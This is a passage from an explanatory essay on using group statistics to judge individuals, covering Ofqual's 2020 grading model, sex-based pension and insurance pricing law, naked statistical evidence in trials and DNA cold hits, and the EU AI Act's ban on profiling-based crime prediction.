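If the first pupil's true score is 70, Kelley's estimates would still average 66 over repeated tests, so the error would not cancel out. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, shows that such estimates conflict with some traditional assumptions of test theory, which include the assumption that each person's errors average zero. The formula makes estimates more accurate overall by accepting a predictable error for unusual pupils, including marking down those who did well at schools where most pupils did badly.

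A statistician could reply that nobody knows which pupils' true level is 70, and that 66 is the best guess for someone who scored 70 at this school. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict the pupil's next exam result, and Ofqual's stated aim was to award the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved. But a grade also recognizes what a pupil has done. Examiners know that luck affects every mark, but in a normal year they don't take four marks off a script because it comes from a weak school.

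More individual evidence would reduce the disagreement. If the first pupil took a second, equally reliable test and averaged 70 over the two, the weight on the school's mean would fall from 20% to 11%, and the estimate would rise to about 68.

### What Ofqual's model did instead

Under Kelley's formula, a pupil who scored 95 at the school averaging 50 would get an estimate of 86, and every extra mark would still add 0.8. Under Ofqual's model, a pupil already ranked first gained nothing by doing better, whether they were one mark ahead of the next pupil or thirty. If the school's distribution had three A*s, a fourth pupil who deserved one could get it only by displacing a classmate or through the national adjustment.

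Predictions made to match a group's distribution can be almost as accurate as Kelley's estimates. In the example, if a large school knew the exact distribution of its pupils' true scores and assigned those scores in order of test score, the average squared error would be 21, compared with 20 for Kelley's estimates. This would also avoid a problem with Kelley's estimates, which bunch too closely around the mean and so produce too few top grades and fails.

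However, Ofqual had to infer the 2020 distribution from earlier pupils. With the same spread of true scores, chance alone typically makes a class's average differ from the school's long-run average by 1.7 points in a class of 35 and 3.2 points in a class of 10. Fitting grades to the long-run distribution shifts the whole class up or down by that amount, except where the difference shows up in GCSE results. The ranking of pupils was also uncertain because it came from teachers, not a test.

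*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) objects that the model judged pupils largely on their predecessors' performance rather than their own merit. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) accepts adjusting teachers' grades using the past relationship between those grades and exam results at a school, provided that staff and grading habits are stable. Its narrower objection is that it is unfair to make individual grades follow the school's record in such detail. If a school's predictions had usually been half a grade too high, for example, the adjustment could remove half a grade without deciding in advance how many pupils could get an A*.

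### Keeping grades comparable

Ofqual's main defence was that some rule had to make grades mean the same thing across schools and years. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) assured schools that, after the adjustments, their pupils could compete fairly with those from earlier and later years. The argument is strong, because if one school predicts the grades its pupils would get on a good day and another predicts those for an average day, equally able pupils get different grades and universities can't tell why. Giving everyone the higher of two grades did not remove the advantage for pupils at the more generous school. It also put people who took their exams in 2019 at a disadvantage when competing with the 2020 group for places or jobs.

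Keeping grades comparable required some correction for generous teachers, but the Economics Observatory points out that Ofqual could have standardized grades in many ways. Ofqual said it couldn't test methods that relied more on teachers' grades, because no earlier year had comparable ones. That was a real difficulty, although Ofqual's tests of its own model also depended on rankings that no teacher had produced.

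Ofqual also considered a formula that always gave teachers' grades the same weight as six pupils. At a school with 30 pupils, if the model predicted that 50% would reach a grade and the teachers said 80%, the result would be 55%. Ofqual rejected this formula because teachers' grades would have kept some influence even in large classes, so schools whose teachers graded generously would have gained.

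The gentler formula also would not have helped the best pupil at a school with no record of A*s. If the teachers of the 35 pupils gave one A* and the model predicted none, the blended prediction would be about 0.3% A*s, which still rounds to no pupils. Both methods adjust the school's grade distribution, but predicting an exceptional pupil's grade requires evidence about that pupil. Ofqual offered exams that autumn, but too late for most university courses starting that year.

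Ofqual considered adjusting grades to reproduce past gaps by sex, ethnicity and socio-economic status, but decided against it, partly because this would have moved some pupils above their classmates on the basis of their group. It was willing, however, to let equally good pupils get different grades because they went to different schools.

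## Pensions and insurance: accurate averages that the law bars

Pupils in England could argue that their school's record was a poor guide to their own work, but both sides in the leading American case on pensions, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), accepted that women live longer than men on average. The department paid retired employees a monthly pension for life, so the average woman's pension cost more than the average man's. It therefore made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, although men and women of the same age, salary and length of service received the same monthly pension. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the higher contributions were illegal sex discrimination.

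### Manhart and the unknowable lifespan

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the word "individual". If a job requires height, an employer can't turn away a tall woman because women are shorter on average. Many of the department's women would likewise die sooner than the average man, so they would get no extra benefit in return for taking home less pay throughout their careers.

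The department objected that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women. Suppose all employees earned the same, with each man paying $100 a month and each woman $114.84. With 10,000 men and 2,000 women, a single contribution of $102.47 would raise the same total, so each man would pay 2.5% more and each woman 10.8% less. The real subsidy may have been smaller, because the plan also paid benefits to survivors, and men's wives tend to outlive women's husbands.

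Stevens replied that group insurance always involves subsidies. For example, unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions, and nobody calls that unfair. He cited figures from around 1950 showing that a 20-year-old American man could expect to live to 70.9 if he was married and 60.6 if he was divorced. That gap is wider than the "few years" the department found between its men and women, but the department did not charge by marital status. It also charged both sexes equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, so by its own standard it was overcharging women for that benefit.

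Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy labor, but nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die. Burger argued that using a reliable statistic in such a case treats people "as individually as it is possible to do". He added that sex captures every cause of women's longer lives, including the unknown ones.

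Burger was right about prediction. If an employer knows only that one employee is a woman and the other is a man, the best forecast is that the woman will live longer. But the department could have treated people more individually. It considered only sex when it set the 14.84%, although Stevens thought that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in lifespan. Burger's principle would also seem to allow pensions priced by race, since a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one. He answered only that the legal exemption he relied on applied to sex and not to race, which doesn't explain why one accurate average would be fairer to use than the other.

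Under the ruling, an employer may still consider how many women it employs, and that women live longer on average, when it estimates the cost of the whole plan, but it may not charge each woman more for that reason.

### Norris and equal monthly payments

Arizona let state employees defer part of their wages until retirement, when they could take a lump sum, payments for a fixed period, or an annuity, which pays a monthly sum until death. The state selected the insurers that provided the annuities, and all of them paid women less. One treated each woman as a man six years younger. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, an employee, would receive $320 a month, compared with $354 for a man who had invested the same amount.

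Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same, because the average woman would collect her smaller payments for longer. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine justices rejected this argument. The annuities have equal value only if someone has used sex to predict how long each person will live, which *Manhart* had ruled out. The decision covered only benefits from contributions made after it.

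If equal numbers of men and women invested the same sum, insurers could pay everyone about $336 a month at no extra cost, with men getting $18 less than before and women $16 more. Raising women's payments to the men's $354 would cost much more. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, cited government estimates that equalizing pension benefits nationally would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year, and that paying women at the men's rate would cost $428 million to $676 million.

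Powell also warned that employers might stop offering annuities, as Arizona had already done after losing in a lower court. Employees who still wanted an annuity had to withdraw their savings, pay tax on the whole amount and buy one on the open market, where insurers could still price by sex. This left those employees worse off, but it was not inevitable, since the University of Minnesota had persuaded two insurers to use the same tables for both sexes.

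### Who pays under a single price

Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 female customers with expected claims of £400 a year each and 1,000 male customers with expected claims of £600. Ignoring expenses and profit, it could charge women £400 and men £600, or everyone £500. At the single price, each woman pays £100 more than her expected claims and each man £100 less, so women as a group transfer £100,000 a year to men, which economists call a cross-subsidy. The single price also fails base-rate tracking, because women and men pay the same average price but have different average claims.

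If some women decide that £500 is too much and leave, the insurer loses customers who paid more than they cost. It then has to raise the price, and more women may leave.

| Women who stay | Price needed to cover claims |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | £500 |
| 600 | £525 |
| 200 | £567 |
| 0 | £600 |

This process is called adverse selection. In the last row, men pay what they would have paid under separate prices, and the women have gone without cover or found it elsewhere.

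How far the process goes depends on what people can do instead. In *Manhart*, leaving the pension plan meant leaving the job, and the department reported no such problem after it equalized contributions in 1975. Drivers must have insurance, and if the law binds every insurer, a woman can't find one that will openly charge women less. Annuities are more vulnerable, because people can choose not to buy them. A man in Arizona who was offered $336 a month could have taken a lump sum and looked for $354 elsewhere, although the immediate tax bill would have discouraged him.

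### Test-Achats and the European ban

A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums and pay them the same benefits under new contracts. But Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*, the political scientist Deborah Mabbett describes this exemption as a compromise. The European Commission had proposed a ban in 2003, but settled for requiring insurers to publish the statistics that justified their prices.

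Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Article 5(2) with effect from 21 December 2012. The judges reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as in comparable situations, so an exemption with no end date defeated its purpose. They did not find the statistics false. Their argument is narrower than Stevens's, because they took from the directive the assumption that the two sexes are comparable, which insurers disputed.

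The American and European rules also apply to different organizations. *Norris* restricts employers but lets insurers sell sex-based annuities directly to the public, while the European ruling restricts insurers themselves. In slides for Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) listed members of occupational pension schemes among those the European ruling did not yet protect, and noted that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could still set prices by sex. As in *Manhart*, sex-based averages could still be used to estimate the cost of a whole pool.

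### Why insurers may still use age

Stevens's argument about women who die early applies equally to age. Some people who retire at 60 die before others who retire at 70, yet the Arizona insurers also set payments by age, and the Court did not object. This is partly because legislators chose which characteristics to protect, and Title VII doesn't list age. In the EU, a 2008 proposal would extend equal treatment to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but ERA, the Academy of European Law, still listed it as a proposal in January 2026.

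A moral argument also supports treating age differently from sex. People age, so a driver who pays more at 18 can expect to pay less at 40, whereas a man who pays more because he is a man usually does so all his life. The argument is weaker for someone who first buys insurance at 75 and never paid the lower rates. Stevens gave another reason to single out sex: sorting people by sex, race or religion tends to preserve traditional assumptions about them.

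Ignoring age would also be much harder in practice. If an annuity paid the same monthly amount for the same investment at 50 and at 80, it would be a bad deal for older buyers. Few 80-year-olds would buy it, and the insurer would have to cut the payments. These arguments show only that barring the use of age would do less for fairness and cause more practical problems, not that age reliably predicts when an individual will die.

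### What happened to premiums

Before the European ban took effect, a study for the German insurance association predicted that young women's car premiums would rise by 11%, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. In Britain, however, premiums fell by £146 overall after the ban and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. These figures come from GoCompare's comparison of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013, cited by Newcastle University (2016). Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a January 2013 newspaper report that the new prices in Germany were higher for everyone.

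Merging two prices should lower one and raise the other, so the ban alone is unlikely to explain either a general fall or a general rise. Insurers might have added a margin because they were unsure which customers they would attract, but costs and competition were also changing, and neither comparison includes a market without the ban. The British figures suggest that young women did worse than other drivers, as the forecast implied, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the ban.

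### Recovering sex from other data

A pricing model can partly reconstruct a characteristic that its designers have removed. If men among the 2,000 drivers in the earlier example tend to drive cars with larger engines, the model can use engine size as a partial substitute for sex, even if engine size itself makes no difference to claims.

| | Large engine | Small engine |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 700 | 300 |
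| Women | 300 | 700 |
| Average claims | £540 | £460 |

An insurer that prices by engine size but not sex will charge £540 for a large engine and £460 for a small one. The average man then pays £516 and the average woman £484, so the ban has cut the gap from £200 to £32. But a woman with a large engine pays £140 more than her expected claims, and £40 more than she would at a single price of £500. If the insurer adds occupation and other facts that together predict sex correctly for 95% of men and 95% of women, its prices become £590 and £410, and the average gap rises to £162. The ban therefore narrows the gap most where an organization knows little else about people, as in a pension plan that uses only salary, age and length of service.

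Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, looked for this effect in a car insurer's data. They compared the industry's usual approach, which is to drop sex and refit the model, with prices that excluded the direct effect of sex without letting other variables take its place. They found that other variables were likely to stand in for sex among younger and older drivers. The same problem can arise with ethnicity. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of a motor insurance portfolio in which standard models that used postcodes but not ethnicity would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority.

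European insurers may still use a factor that affects risk in its own right, even if it is more common in one sex. According to Grennan, a high-performance engine is a fairly clear example, but a lower premium for nurses might reflect how they live or just that most of them are women. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in its guide *Test-Achats*, considers it unlawful to use a pure substitute for sex, such as shoe size, and warns that pricing by occupation, as with builders, can be indirect discrimination.

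One way to tell the difference is to compare people of the same sex. If female nurses make no fewer claims than other women, and male nurses no fewer than other men, the discount for nurses is really a discount for women. In the engine example, the same comparison would show that men cost £600 and women £400 whatever they drive.

The London study's remedy uses this information to set prices. The insurer first fits a model that includes the protected characteristic, so that the model doesn't attribute the effect of sex to engine size. It then averages each customer's price over both sexes. Every driver in the example would pay £500, halfway between £400 and £600. If large engines themselves added £50 to claims, their drivers would pay £50 more, and the average man would pay £20 more than the average woman because more men have them. This method seems to fit the European rule. The European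 Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) describe that rule as a ban on using sex in ways that result in different premiums or benefits for individuals.

An insurer has to know the sex of its customers, or at least of a representative sample, to remove the influence of sex on its prices. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, reports that many British motor insurers have deleted sex from their training data. Their models can still produce different prices for women and men based on cars and occupations, and without data on sex the insurers can't easily measure or correct the difference.

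## Trials and policing: why a group rate may not be enough against a person

In *Manhart*, an employer lost because a statute stopped it from charging each woman according to an accurate average. Courts also resist group averages when no statute forbids them. In February 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and drove away. She could not identify the bus, so she sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a regular line on that street. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, and most buses on the street were probably Rapid Transit's. But in 1945 the state's highest court ruled against her because "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough.

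### The bus, the rodeo and the prison yard

Legal scholars have built simpler cases on the same pattern. In each one, everybody accepts the figures and nobody has any other evidence.

| Case | Agreed facts | Probability against the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | A bus causes harm, and the Blue Bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area | 90% |
| Rodeo | Of 1,000 spectators, 499 paid, and the organizers issued no tickets | 50.1% |
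| Prison yard | Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 join in killing a guard | 99% |

This version of the bus case comes from the philosopher Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, and the rodeo case from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Charles Nesson devised the prison yard case in 1979. The first two are civil claims, so a probability above 50% should be enough. The third is a criminal charge, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a 99% probability seems to leave very little doubt. Yet most people who consider these cases think the defendant should win in all three.

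Cohen points out that if the rodeo's organizers could win against one spectator, they could win against all of them and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Ruling against everyone would still produce fewer errors than ruling for everyone, 499 rather than 501. In the prison yard, convicting everyone would produce one wrong verdict and acquitting everyone would produce 99.

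Puzzlingly, courts accept other evidence that is wrong more often. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, compares the yard with a witness who is right 95% of the time and says that a prisoner called Hank took part. Most people would convict Hank on her word but not on the 99%. The comparison needs care, because the odds of guilt in Nesson's yard were already 99 to 1, and her testimony about it would raise the probability above 99.9%. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, avoid this problem by making the two probabilities equal. They compare a company that owns 70% of the buses with a witness who is right about 70 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus's. A court would normally accept only the witness's evidence.

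Some scholars think this preference is a bias, and that courts would make fewer mistakes without it. Ross notes that psychologists have also found it in experiments and call it the Wells effect. Another response is that a plaintiff who offers only a market share has probably failed to look for better evidence, or is hiding it. That suspicion is reasonable in the bus case, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* observes, nobody is to blame for the lack of evidence in the prison yard case.

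### What a witness has that a percentage lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and one pellet kills the victim. That pellet is 95% likely to be Tice's, but Thomson thinks it would be unjust to convict him on that basis of murder rather than attempted murder.

In her view, the evidence lacks a causal connection to the defendant's act. In another of her cases, a cab causes an accident in a town where 60% of the cabs are red. Testimony that the cab looked red would have such a connection, because the cab being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence of a drunken party for the red cabs' drivers that evening would also count, because the party would help explain the accident. The proportion of red cabs in town neither helps explain the accident nor results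 from it, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck.

Statistical evidence can pass this test. For example, if the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, a policy of discrimination could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

Smith objects that a witness may be lying or hallucinating, in which case nothing connects the testimony to the defendant. A court with no reason to suspect this still acts properly when it relies on the witness. Thomson can answer that jurors need only be sure enough, by the standard for that kind of trial, that the connection exists. But she then has to explain why 70% confidence in a connection should count for more than 90% confidence in the conclusion.

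Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. From the odds alone, the owner of a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning can be almost certain that it lost, but doesn't know that it did. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if a misprint is just as likely as a win, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if the ticket had won. Similarly, a reliable witness would probably not have named Blue Bus if the bus had belonged to another company, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

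In Smith's counterexample, looters and one paying customer carry 100 televisions out of a shop, and the police stop Joe with one of them. If Joe stole it on impulse, the evidence against him is sensitive, because had he not stolen it, he would have left without a television and the police would have had no evidence. Convicting him on a 99% chance that he is guilty still seems wrong. A court also could not apply the test, because whether the evidence is sensitive depends on whether Joe is guilty. The example does not refute Enoch and colleagues, who claim only that sensitivity separates the two kinds of evidence in central cases, but it shows that something else must explain the unease about convicting Joe.

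Smith's own explanation is that a witness who was wrong about the bus must have been wrong for a reason, such as a lie, a trick of the light or a false logo. No such reason is needed if the bus was one of the 10% that belonged to other companies. He says that evidence gives "normic support" to a claim when, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need more explanation than its truth, and he thinks a verdict against a defendant always requires such support. He would probably also require a minimum probability, because many small sources of error can make a witness unreliable even though each mistake would have an explanation.

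Enoch and colleagues reply that it is unclear what makes a mistake call for explanation, and that an innocent prisoner suffers just as much from a mistake that doesn't call for one. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that meets a philosopher's standard for knowledge, and the other ignores that standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge. This argument is a serious problem for all three accounts, including their own. They conclude that sensitivity explains the intuition but doesn't give the law a reason to follow it.

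### Incentives to obey the law

Enoch and colleagues find a practical reason not to rely on a group rate alone, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of a defendant's character. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98% of the crowd has climbed in and courts rely on that figure, he will lose in court even if he pays. If most people have paid, the figure will protect him even if he climbs. Either way, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to pay. A camera on the fence would give him one, because what it records depends on what he does.

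The argument also applies to the prison yard case, where a prisoner who sees 98 others attacking would expect to be convicted whether or not he joined them. It explains less well why courts accept evidence of motive, since a person often has the motive before deciding whether to commit the crime. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they accept that their argument gives courts no reason to distrust statistics where the incentives are weak or point the other way.

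In the bus case, the companies' incentives depend on the remedy. If Blue Bus had to pay for every unwitnessed accident because it owns 90% of the buses, it would pay for its competitors' accidents too, and they would have no financial reason to drive carefully when nobody was watching. Making each company pay in proportion to its share would correct this, at least on average. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court took that approach to manufacturers of a drug that had caused cancer, because the plaintiff could not tell whose product had harmed her. Courts can divide damages this way, but they can't sensibly give each of 100 prisoners 99% of a murder sentence.

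### A match in a DNA database

Police sometimes identify a suspect solely by comparing DNA from a crime scene with a database, a match known as a cold hit. The FBI reported its first cold hit in July 1999, linking six sexual assaults in Washington, D.C., to three in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Oxford University Press (2025). Roth (2010), in *Safety in Numbers?*, describes a new type of prosecution that relies almost entirely on the statistics of such a match. If courts may convict on these statistics, any account of the prison yard case has to explain how they differ from the group rate there.

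In 2008 a California jury convicted John Puckett of a murder committed in 1972. The DNA sample was badly degraded, and a search of 338,000 profiles had led to him. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics* reports that the prosecution had no direct evidence, only the match, his criminal record and his presence in the Bay Area at the time. A random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching, but Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* explains that many statisticians consider that the wrong figure after a search of so many profiles. Even if the killer's profile was not in the database, the search had about a 26% chance of producing at least one match.

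The probability that Puckett left the sample depends on how many other people could have left it. If 2 million men were equally likely suspects before the match, about 1.8 innocent men would match by chance, and the match alone would make it only about 35% likely that the sample was his. Clearing the other people in the database would raise this probability a little, and his record and whereabouts would raise it further. A court should therefore check that the probability is high before asking whether a high probability is enough.

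Much rarer DNA profiles solve that problem. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), an appeals court held that a match can be sufficient if the chance of another source is one in a quintillion and the DNA's location, quantity and type rule out casual contact. At that level, a laboratory error is far more likely than a coincidental match.

The sensitivity account supports convicting on a DNA match, because if the defendant had not committed the crime, his DNA would probably not have been there. The incentive account also supports it, because people can avoid leaving DNA at a crime scene by not committing the crime. On Thomson's account, the answer depends on how rare the DNA profile is. She imagines a witness who sees a killer with four unusual features, all of which are found together in one man in 10 million. With a billion men in the world, 100 would fit, and a defendant with all four features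 would have a 1% chance of being the killer. If the killer also had a feature so rare that only the defendant could have it, Thomson would count the testimony as evidence against the defendant individually.

Smith's account rules out a conviction on the match alone, because a coincidental match would need no explanation. He accepts that this could be a reason to doubt his standard rather than the conviction. It seems a serious problem for the standard, since a court could not convict on a match with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of coincidence but could convict on the word of a witness who is wrong one time in 20.

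Likelihood ratios offer a simpler way to separate the cases. The facts about the prison yard are equally probable whether Hank was one of the 99 or the one who stood aside, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and the 99% is only a base rate. The DNA match in Puckett's case had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million. Some scholars have proposed judging proof by this ratio, although Christian Dahlman argues that statistics like those from the yard can have a ratio well above 1. The ratio depends partly on whom Hank is compared with, because among everyone in the prison, being in the yard is strong evidence of guilt. A high ratio is also not enough by itself, since a ratio of 1.1 million left the probability of Puckett's guilt at about 35%. A workable rule would need both a high probability of guilt and some evidence that distinguishes the defendant from the rest of the group.

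### The right to be treated as an individual

People often object that statistical evidence fails to treat the defendant as an individual. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalization against such complaints in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He and others have argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, that any evidence places a person in a class. Jurors, for example, believe a witness because people who saw an event from that distance, in that light, are usually right. If a right to be treated as an individual forbade inferences from other cases, it would therefore forbid trials as well.

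Philosophers who defend the right therefore define it more narrowly. For Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, convicting Hank would respect the right if the court had looked for other evidence. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that decision-makers should instead give reasonable weight to how people have used their freedom to shape their own lives, and should not predict people's choices in ways that belittle their ability to choose. This gives Hank a better complaint, because the court's only reason for assuming that he joined an attack is that the men around him did. But Eidelson's view doesn't obviously help Blue Bus, because a company has no life of its own to shape.

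Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, connects the right to policing, bail and sentencing. She argues that the wrongdoing of some members of a group does not weaken other members' claim to be free of extra searches, detention or punishment. Statistics are acceptable if they meet three conditions:

- **Control:** people can deliberately avoid having the characteristic that counts against them, and law-abiding people have a real chance to do so.
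- **Transparency:** people know that the authorities use it.
- **Burdens:** any unavoidable extra cost brings a greater benefit to the people who bear it.

Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate could meet these conditions, but living in a high-crime neighbourhood could not. Police might worry that criminals will avoid any published warning sign. Jorgensen replies that avoiding the sign makes the crime harder to commit if the two are closely tied, as preparations for a bombing are to the bombing itself.

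The control condition would prevent courts from using some informative facts. Jorgensen cites research in which a model using only a person's age and number of earlier convictions predicted re-arrest at least as well as COMPAS, which used up to 137 facts. People can avoid convictions, at least if the courts are fair, but they can't change their age. A 19-year-old with one conviction may well be a higher risk than a 50-year-old with one, yet her condition seems to prohibit treating the younger person more harshly because of age. She accepts this loss of information because a general fall in crime doesn't compensate the particular person who bears the burden of achieving it. Her argument is more persuasive when that burden is a long sentence than when it is a brief check.

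### Whether moral stakes change what to believe

Smith thinks that believing Joe is a thief on the evidence of the 99% alone does Joe an injustice, even if the believer tells no one. A general version of this idea, called moral encroachment, is defended by several philosophers, including Rima Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen (earlier work published as Renée Bolinger). They hold that the amount of evidence a belief about a person requires depends partly on the moral stakes for that person.

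In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a club in Washington, and a woman there told him to fetch her coat. Philosophers who discuss the case usually suppose that nearly every other black man in the building was on the staff, which would make her guess that Franklin was too statistically reasonable. Basu argues that such a belief, and not just the order that follows from it, can wrong a person.

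Critics reply that morality governs acts, not degrees of confidence. If 95% of the black men in the club were staff and the woman knew nothing else about Franklin, they argue, she was right to be 95% confident that he was staff, and lowering that figure out of respect would have been a mistake about the facts. In their view, she was wrong to act on it when she could have looked at his clothes or asked an attendant. Smith partly agrees, since he allows that one may believe Joe is very likely a thief. Moss is less ready to separate acts from degrees of confidence in this way, because she thinks that probabilistic beliefs can also be knowledge or fall short of it.

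Higher stakes alone do not explain why a witness is better than a percentage. To acquit Hank on the yard's figures, a court would have to treat convicting an innocent person as more than 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. It would then convict only when guilt was more than 99% likely, so it would also have to acquit when a witness's testimony made guilt 95% likely.

Defenders of moral encroachment therefore need to distinguish between kinds of evidence. Moss argues that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a generalization, and that while they do, they cannot know that the person fits it. But a juror could say the same about the possibility that a witness is mistaken. Jorgensen suggests that harming someone requires confidence that would survive new information. If a witness who is right 95% of the time said that Hank stood aside, the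 probability that Hank is guilty would drop from 99% to 84%. But further evidence could overturn almost any verdict, and assuring the jury that no more evidence exists would not make the 99% seem a fairer basis for convicting him.

The critics' distinction is more useful for a model that reports probabilities. A score of 0.99 for Hank is correct on the agreed facts. The dispute is over whether anyone may treat that score as a finding of guilt.

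### When a prediction is purely statistical

Holm extends the argument from verdicts to loans, medical appointments and child protection. He begins with Lara Buchak's example of a phone that disappears from a room containing only Jake and Barbara. Men are 10 times as likely as women to steal phones, so the chance that Jake took it is about 91%. It would still be wrong to blame him, because blame requires a belief that he did it, not just a high probability. Holm argues that allocating a resource works the same way. An applicant deserves a loan because of their ability to repay it, so a bank needs a justified belief about that applicant, which purely statistical evidence can't provide.

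One of Holm's examples is a program that examines images of diabetic patients' retinas and decides who should see a specialist. One patient, Harry, gets a score of 2 out of 10 because 2 in 10 patients with similar images have the eye disease. Holm considers this purely statistical, like the evidence against Hank. But the disease causes the changes the program looks for, and if Harry had it, his images would probably look different. By both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test, the scan is evidence about Harry. A loan score based on age and neighbourhood is much more like the evidence in the prison yard case. The important difference is therefore the information a model uses, not whether a model or a person makes the judgement.

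In another example, a county investigates reports of child mistreatment only if an algorithm classifies them as genuine. The county dismisses a report about Hannah because only 30% of similar children are being mistreated. The cut-off is the more obvious fault, though better evidence would also help. At 30%, a visit is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than about 2.3 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, and it is surely much worse than that.

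Holm allows exceptions to his conclusion. He finds it hard to accept that clinics should stop screening retinas by algorithm, and says that gains in efficiency can justify relying on statistics if the authorities explain why. An investigation also commits the authorities to much less than a verdict does, so a 30% risk can justify visiting Hannah's home without justifying punishing her parents.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

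European Union law makes a version of this distinction. Article 5(1)(d) of the 2024 AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

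Recital 42 explains the ban by citing the presumption of innocence and stating that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It gives examples of characteristics that cannot justify a prediction by themselves, including nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debt and type of car. The ban does not cover tools that work without profiling individuals, such as those that look for suspicious transactions by companies or use known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs.

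The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act are not binding, and only courts can settle what the Act means. One of their examples of a prohibited system predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Forecasts of where crime will occur are generally outside the ban, but the ban still applies if the police use a forecast about a neighbourhood to profile a particular resident.

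The exception for facts linked to a crime resembles Thomson's requirement of a causal connection. A purchase of bomb-making materials could help explain a later attack, while the buyer's place of birth could not. But the Act would not settle the prison yard case, because Hank's presence there is a verifiable fact about a crime that has already happened. It is also unclear how far the ban applies to scores like COMPAS, which combine personal characteristics with a criminal record, because an earlier conviction is a fact about a different crime from the one the score predicts.

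The ban applies only to assessments based "solely" on a profile, so a police force that adds relevant facts about criminal activity may escape it, even if the prediction still depends mostly on the profile. Instead of banning police systems that use more than a profile to assess the risk of offending, the Act classifies them as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight.

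The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties followed that August. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities, including the police, can be fined.

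## The surgeon puzzle: how people and language models use group rates

Laws such as the AI Act limit how far officials may rely on a group profile. Psychologists have studied how people use group rates when no law applies, often with a puzzle about a man and a woman who work at a hospital. One is a doctor and the other is a nurse, but we aren't told which. If the man has performed surgery, how likely is he to be the doctor? If the woman has performed surgery instead, is she just as likely to be the doctor?

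Most people say she is. Whether they are right depends on what share of nurses perform surgery. Suppose that the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor, because more doctors are men and more nurses are women, and that 60% of doctors perform surgery.

| Nurses who perform surgery | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a man who operated is the doctor | Chance that a woman who operated is the doctor |
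|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 60 | 99% | 96% |
| None | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

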